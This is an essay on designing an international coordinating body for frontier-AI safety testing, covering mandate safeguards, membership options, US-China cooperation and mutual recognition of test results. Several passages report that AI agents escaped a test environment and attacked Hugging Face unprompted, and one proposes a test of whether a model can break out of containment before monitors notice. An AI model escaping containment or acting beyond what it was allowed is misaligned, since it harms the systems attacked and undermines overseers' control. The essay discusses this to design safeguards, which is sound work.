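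Requiring eight of 12 board votes to change the mandate protects it from a sudden majority, but not from changes that nobody puts to a vote. It also wouldn't bind a government that owns the body, and Kyle and Lutnick each changed an institute's stated aims by announcement. A law is harder to change. Four U.S. senators proposed one in February 2026, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools*. But a legislature can also change its priorities, and it may take years to correct a mistake.

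A ceiling on outside commissions limits how far new money can redirect the body's work. It should be measured in staff time, because even a low-priced commission can occupy scarce specialists. Suppose a body has 100 technical staff, six of them biologists, and lets commissions take 10 per cent of its time. A project that occupies five of the biologists is within the limit for the whole body, but it leaves only one to test whether AI models give help with pathogens. The body should therefore apply the ceiling to each team as well. Even then, the largest funders can still attach requests to the core grant.

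When two functions conflict, the founders can put them in separate units. The announcement that renamed the UK institute also publicised a government agreement with Anthropic on public services and economic growth. A different unit, Sovereign AI, handled the agreement, so the people who test Anthropic's models didn't also have to pursue a partnership with the company. But both units served the same technology secretary, who could put the partnership ahead of an unfavourable test result. Separate units work better when each has its own budget and publishes without the other's approval, though a small body may not have enough managers for this.

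Outside reviewers can catch gradual change if they see every project and the hours spent on it. Every three years, they could calculate how much of the work the founders would have recognised as part of the mandate. Because the field is so small, some reviewers will hope for a grant from the body they are reviewing. The board can also ignore their report, so the charter should require it to publish the report and answer it within 90 days.

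An expiry date forces a decision about whether to renew the body's mandate. The international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio leads began with a one-year mandate, which Pouget and colleagues read as an implicit admission that later editions might need a different form. One year is far too short for a body that has to recruit scientists and negotiate access. A six-year term, with a decision on renewal by the end of the fourth year, would give staff two years' notice. But a developer that dislikes the body's tests could delay them until the body closes. The core evaluations should therefore continue unless the board votes to end them, while any function added later should end unless the board votes to keep it.

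### An entry test for new work

A written test makes the body explain each new project before it starts. Adan and colleagues suggested three criteria for the International Network's work: its importance, its fit with the members' skills, and whether collaboration would improve it. A coordinating body could turn these, together with the IPCC's rule, into five questions:

1. Which function in the mandate covers the work?
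2. Which severe risk from frontier AI does it concern, and whose decision could the result change?
3. Could another organisation do it about as well?
4. Can the body do it without recommending a policy or favouring a country or company?
5. Who asked for it, who will pay, and what current work will stop?

Staff who want a project will find a severe risk for it to address, so someone who didn't propose it should decide whether it fits the mandate, and the body should publish those decisions. If the body accepts 39 of 40 requests, this check is probably a formality.

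Suppose a foundation offers the body $4 million a year to rate chatbots for children. The body should decline, though refusing would be unpleasant because the harm can be grave and many chatbots run on frontier models. A useful rating would depend heavily on age checks, parental controls and how a company encourages children to keep chatting. Consumer groups and child-safety organisations can examine these and know more about children, so the body should offer its testing software to a group that takes the job on. The body could still study whether frontier models manipulate their users, including children, because that is a question about the models.

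The UK institute set the limits of its mandate differently when it took on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It had a minister's instruction and the Home Office as a partner. A coordinating body would have neither, and much less claim to expertise in crime.

The October letter that called for containment standards had about 400 signatories from 34 countries. They also wanted frontier models kept off external networks at first, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026). A developer of a cyber-capable model might ask the coordinating body whether the model could escape a test environment.

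This passes easily because it is an evaluation, it concerns attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and the result could change whether the developer runs a test at all. The body could copy the environment, put a harmless target outside it and give the model a task it can't finish inside. It would record how often the model got out and how long the developer's monitors took to notice. The body should insist on publishing a summary and offering the same test to other developers, because otherwise it would be working as a private consultant. It could also offer its protocol to whoever writes containment standards.

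**Ranking countries' AI competitiveness.** This request fails on the second and fourth questions. A ranking is about commercial and political strength, and its author has to decide how much each kind counts. Suppose country A scores 90 for its models and 40 for its chips, and country B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 70 to 65. If models count for 70 per cent, A leads by 75 to 66. No experiment can establish the right weights, and the ranked countries' governments would lobby for the ones that suited them.

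Some of the same measurements would still be legitimate, such as the UK institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability. A minister could use that figure in a speech about beating China. The body can't prevent this, but it can decline to produce a league table itself.

### When a new risk isn't on the list

Each of these protections makes it harder to respond to something the founders didn't foresee. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick told the American centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anybody telling them to. The words "such as" leave room for the centre to study that danger. The word "demonstrable" is a bigger obstacle than the list of examples, because somebody usually has to study a new danger before anyone can demonstrate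 it.

Kyle avoided this problem by writing that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from the models themselves, but that the country must not ignore them. A mandate should likewise state a broad purpose and leave the list of particular risks to a document that is easier to change.

| What might change | How often | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and forbidden functions | Rarely | Eight of 12 board members, in two votes six months apart |
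| List of risks to study | Every year | A simple majority of the board, with published reasons |
| Tests | Whenever one stops working | Scientific staff, who publish each change |
| Thresholds | Twice a year at most | Scientific staff, before they see the next model's score |

The body could also reserve a tenth of its staff time for risks that aren't on the list. After a year, the board would either add the risk to the list or end the work on it. This gives researchers some freedom to follow an odd result without making every interesting problem a permanent part of the body's work.

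Changes to tests will often be urgent. The American centre gave the public 90 days to comment on its draft guide to uplift, which is reasonable for general guidance but much too long when models have learned to cheat on a test. In that case, staff should fix the test immediately and ask for comments afterwards.

Thresholds need closer watching, because moving one can change what the body does without changing its purpose. Suppose the body warns governments about any model that takes over a simulated network in more than 20 per cent of attempts, and six of the last eight models exceeded that threshold. If staff then raise it to 60 per cent, for what may be good technical reasons, only two of the eight would have triggered a warning. Before a new threshold takes effect, the body should publish how it would have changed past results. If more than a quarter of those results would have been reversed,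 the board should decide whether to adopt the new threshold.

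## Which countries take part

A coordinating body may have no authority over a model built in a country that isn't a member. Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, but a cyberattack or new pathogen created with their models could harm people anywhere. The founders therefore have to decide which countries can join, what information each member can see, and whose test results the others will accept.

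### Four arrangements

Suppose a company in California finishes a model that can take over weakly defended networks, and eight months later a Chinese company publishes the weights of one that can do the same.

A **national body whose tests others adopt** would deal with the Californian model fastest. One government can call the company the same day, and few people see secret information. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body of this kind, which would start under American leadership. But other countries would have no vote on its tests. The Chinese company would have to take them only if it wanted to sell in the United States, and it could still let anyone download its model.

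A **club of allies** could require tests for access to all its members' markets, which a developer would find harder to ignore. Members that already exchange intelligence could also share findings about cyberattacks. Without the United States, though, the club would have few leading developers of its own to test.

In a **network of national institutes**, such as the International Network, each institute keeps its own agreements with companies and decides which results to pass on. Adan and colleagues advised against companies giving the Network itself access to unreleased models. One reason was that companies probably cooperate with the American and British institutes partly because those governments can pressure them, which the Network can't.

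A **body open to all states** has the best claim to represent everyone at risk, and China and the United States could both join. But companies would have to assume that anything they told it might reach a rival government.

The table gives rough judgements of each.

| | Speed | Access to companies | Protection of secrets | Legitimacy | Reach over Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National body | Days | Strong at home, if the body is American | Best | Weak abroad | Those that want to sell in its market |
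| Club of allies | Weeks | Strong only if the US belongs | Good | Moderate | Those that want to sell in any member's market |
| Network of institutes | Days for one institute, months for a joint decision | Whatever each member has at home | Good, since members choose what to share | Moderate, growing with membership | None unless Chinese institutions join |
| Body open to all | Weeks for a report, years for a rule | Weak | Poorest | Broadest | Depends on the Chinese government |

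Any of the four could test the Chinese model once its weights were public, but only some could test it earlier, in time to warn defenders.

### Where governments stood in early December 2026

Governments were trying versions of several of these arrangements at once, and some governments belonged to more than one. Kenya, for example, is a founding member of the International Network, endorsed a September call for a UN-backed institution, and signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-led organisation in July.

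On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. By August it had 38 signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the original 29, and notes that WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. President Xi Jinping had promoted the idea at a summit in 2025, saying the body could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

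No major Western democracy has joined WAICO. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) describes it as aimed at countries that mainly want computing power, models in their own languages, and AI for healthcare and farming. Those are reasonable things to want, and a body that only tests for catastrophic risks offers none of them. But providing them would not give WAICO the staff or the access to test frontier models.

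China says that WAICO is open to everyone. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The invitation carried little risk for China, because the United States was very unlikely to accept. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in August American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. A country like Kenya might then have to choose between Chinese training programmes and its place among the Western testers.

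The September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, came from the leaders of Finland and Norway. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters, though other counts differ slightly. The leaders wanted compulsory tests before release, and evaluators with enough access to do them properly. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they named no thresholds and that the statement is not binding.

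The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories when the statement came out, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The signatories could agree on strict tests partly because few of them have a leading developer that would have to take the tests.

Seven weeks later, three of the missing countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and said the International Network could help make results comparable. They did not ask for a new UN institution,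 and agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. These limited commitments may have made it easier for Britain, France and Japan to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The Paris group is the nearest thing to a club of allies, but it does not include the American government.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers, have mostly dealt with each other directly. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology. Trump also set limits, saying that America led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

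He did not quantify that lead. The UK institute put two Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, though only on cyber tasks. If the British figure is closer to the truth, the United States has less time to rely on its lead, which gives it more reason to want an arrangement that includes China.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

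Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected. After returning home, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

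An incident channel would still be useful by itself. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent that mistake, but only if somebody had noticed the agents.

### The UN and the Dumfries House Principles

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject without making binding rules. The panel is more useful for a coordinating body than the Dialogue. On 21 September it published a report on lessons from the Hugging Face attack, only 26 days after METR and Redwood Research published theirs. An organisation open to every state can evidently work quickly when it assesses evidence and doesn't need the states to agree on a rule.

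According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the panel concluded that the usual safeguards were not keeping up with AI. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power: limits on agents' tools, records of what the agents do, monitoring, and a way to cut them off. It did not predict a serious loss of control. Developers in any country could use this advice, but the panel can't check whether they do.

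China says it wants AI governance to happen within the UN, though it founded WAICO outside the UN. At the July launch of a UN-backed network of training centres, a Chinese diplomat argued that the UN framework would let all countries take part equally, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). A Fudan University centre in Shanghai is a founding member of the network.

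King Charles's Dumfries House Principles came from companies and civil society instead of governments. The Ditchley Foundation, which works on British-American relations, led confidential talks on the text after a September meeting at the King's house in Scotland. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026) summarises the ten principles:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
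2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI should serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not go unchecked.
5. People must remain responsible when the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
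9. AI can and should create more opportunities for decent work.
10. It can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

A company would find it hard to violate most of these, because nobody has defined "imprudent" or "unfair". IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the aim was to set out values and limits for judging later choices.

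One passage goes further and says that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. That is a notable concession by American developers, since it means that their own promises are not enough. But Infobae names no Chinese company among the participants, and an agreement on autonomous replication that left out Chinese developers would be seriously incomplete. Stuart Russell, who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but said that recent cyberattacks showed why companies can't keep deciding these matters alone.

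### What rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use this case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* to show that the decision to share a safety technology with a rival depends on the technology.

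They judge each kind of cooperation by four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess four areas of work against these risks. They find research on verification and shared protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but do not fully rank the four areas.

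| Area | Judgement | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Less challenging | Ways to confirm how much computing a training run used | Details of chips or of a data centre's security |
| Protocols | Less challenging | A common definition of an incident | Detailed national security practices |
| Infrastructure | More challenging | General testing software such as Inspect | A shared cluster of chips |
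| Evaluations | More challenging | Tests for false or biased content | Cyber tests and ways to draw out a model's full ability |

*Verification* here means checking a claim. If a Chinese company declares how much computing power it used to train a model, an inspector could confirm the figure without learning how the model works. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty used a similar idea, letting countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still see more than they should. A country that helped design the checking equipment might also build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying people to find flaws.

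Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that a government will push for a standard that suits its own companies.

Evaluations are harder to share because good testers discover ways to make a model perform better. Telling early language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers later built the idea into products. An American tester who taught a Chinese colleague a similar technique would be sharing a way to improve models as well as a way to test them.

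I find the two groups convincing, but they reflect the researchers' judgement, and the researchers did not try to compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. The tests that are riskiest for rivals to share, on cyberattacks and pathogens, are also among the most important for safety. A joint definition of an incident would be easy to agree on but would do little to show which models are dangerous.

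Testing the systems that monitor and control AI looks like a useful and fairly safe topic for rivals to work on together. Bucknall and colleagues think they could do so without many of the risks of testing the models themselves. They wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and the attack has made the subject more urgent. American and Chinese researchers could agree on how to measure whether a monitor notices an agent leaving its test environment. Each side would run the test in its own country and would not disclose any weakness it had not yet fixed.

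Bessent's plans for the US-China dialogue also fall mostly within the easier areas. An incident channel needs a shared definition of an incident and a contact list. An exchange on testing before release would be low-risk if it covered only when to test and for which dangers, but not if it extended to methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

### Whether China should join the government network

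China was not among the ten founding members of the International Network. Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership that could allow it to take part. Core members, with established institutes, would vote and see everything the Network shared. Associate members would join working groups and see some shared material, but could not vote. Observers, which could include universities and companies, would give expert advice on particular projects.

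The case for including China is that its developers are close to the frontier and release models that anyone can download. A shared testing method that no Chinese laboratory uses would miss some of the models that criminals are most likely to run. Chinese testers might also spot faults that others overlook, particularly in Chinese-language tests.

Associate membership would give the Chinese government a formal role without access to the most sensitive work. Britain similarly invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not all at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The most likely objection is that the other members would say less with Chinese officials in the room. The United States already did not take part in the Network's third joint exercise, and admitting China could give it a reason to leave.

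China might also refuse a seat without a vote. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies declared their opposition to "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. They would probably see a body that gave China a seat but no vote as one of these circles. Since July, China has also had its own organisation to offer as an alternative.

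Adan and colleagues instead propose inviting particular Chinese institutions as observers. They suggest the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used evaluation platform called OpenCompass, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Another candidate, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests models but belongs to a government ministry. Inviting institutions would bring in experts and avoid a diplomatic argument about rank.

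These institutions are not clearly separate from the state, since the Shanghai AI Lab has government backing too. The Network should assume that anything it tells an observer may reach the Chinese government, and should therefore choose projects with nothing secret in them. That risk is not a good reason to refuse to work together on a definition of an incident. A more practical weakness is that a university can't commit a Chinese company to anything.

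American sanctions may hinder even academic work. In March 2026, several Chinese scientific groups boycotted a leading AI conference after it used a US sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers. A coordinating body based in the United States could face the same problem, so it should get legal advice before inviting anyone. Meeting in a third country might make participation politically easier. Tsinghua researchers and people from American companies worked on the Singapore Consensus, though as individuals.

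On balance, the Network should start with observers and one-year projects. If a project went badly, its members could let it end without expelling anybody. Full Chinese membership makes sense only if the two governments first settle what they are willing to share. By early December, they had announced little more than an intention to talk.

### Accepting another country's tests

Ten institutes that each tested the same eight new models a year would run 80 evaluations. If they accepted one another's results, they would need only eight, plus a few repeats to check the work. Governments already use this arrangement, called *mutual recognition*, in other fields, such as medicine, where American and European regulators rely on each other's factory inspections.

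The Paris declaration allows the same approach in AI. Its signatories committed to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a government could recognise a standard that another had written. But they did not agree on procedures for approving laboratories, repeating tests or withdrawing recognition, all of which a working agreement would need.

The governments would first agree on a common method, covering the test, the harness, the budget and the rule for marking. Each would then accept the others' measurements but draw its own conclusions from them. Britain could accept an American finding that a model took over a network in 12 of 40 attempts and still set a stricter threshold than the United States.

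**Accredited laboratories.** An accreditor would check each laboratory's staff and security, and have it repeat a known test on an older model. A laboratory would not qualify if its result was far from the established score. The accreditor should include people from other countries, because a government may be lenient with its own institute. It should also be separate from the coordinating body, for the same reasons that the model mandate excludes accreditation.

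**Sample retests.** Suppose a laboratory tests 20 models a year and gets two of them badly wrong. If a foreign partner repeats five tests chosen at random, its chance of picking at least one of the bad results is:

1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%

With ten retests the chance rises to 76 per cent. Five retests a year would also be enough over time. If the laboratory kept making two such errors a year, the partner would have an 83 per cent chance of picking at least one of the affected tests within three years. The partner should also retest any result that seems surprisingly good for a company that the laboratory's government wants to protect.

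To repeat a test, a partner needs the model as well as the protocol. After the White House interrupted Britain's early access in September, no partner could safely assume that it would get the model. The agreement should therefore require each government to let its developers supply models for retests, and should suspend recognition of any result that a partner has asked to check but can't.

**Suspension.** The partners should decide in advance how large a disagreement they will tolerate. If the first laboratory reports 2 successes in 40 attempts and the second reports 12 in 40, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The partners would then stop accepting the first laboratory's new results, mark its recent ones as unconfirmed, and look for the cause, which could be innocent, such as a different version of the harness.

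This step should be automatic, because governments are reluctant to accuse allies and tempted to accuse countries they have trade disputes with. Aviation shows what happens when trust fails without such a rule. Other countries had long relied heavily on American certification of Boeing's aircraft, and disagreement came into the open only after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. In March 2019, after the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator later carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

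The United States and China are much further from recognizing each other's tests, since neither would trust the other's results on a cyber test. They may also measure different things. China published official guidelines in 2026 for its own system of AI measurement, including technical standards, according to *КМГ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

The two countries could begin by testing how often one open-weight model makes false statements in English and Chinese. Laboratories in both countries would download the same weights, without needing a company's permission or revealing secrets, and publish their scores on the same day. If the scores differed, the laboratories would have found a fault in the method while very little depended on it.
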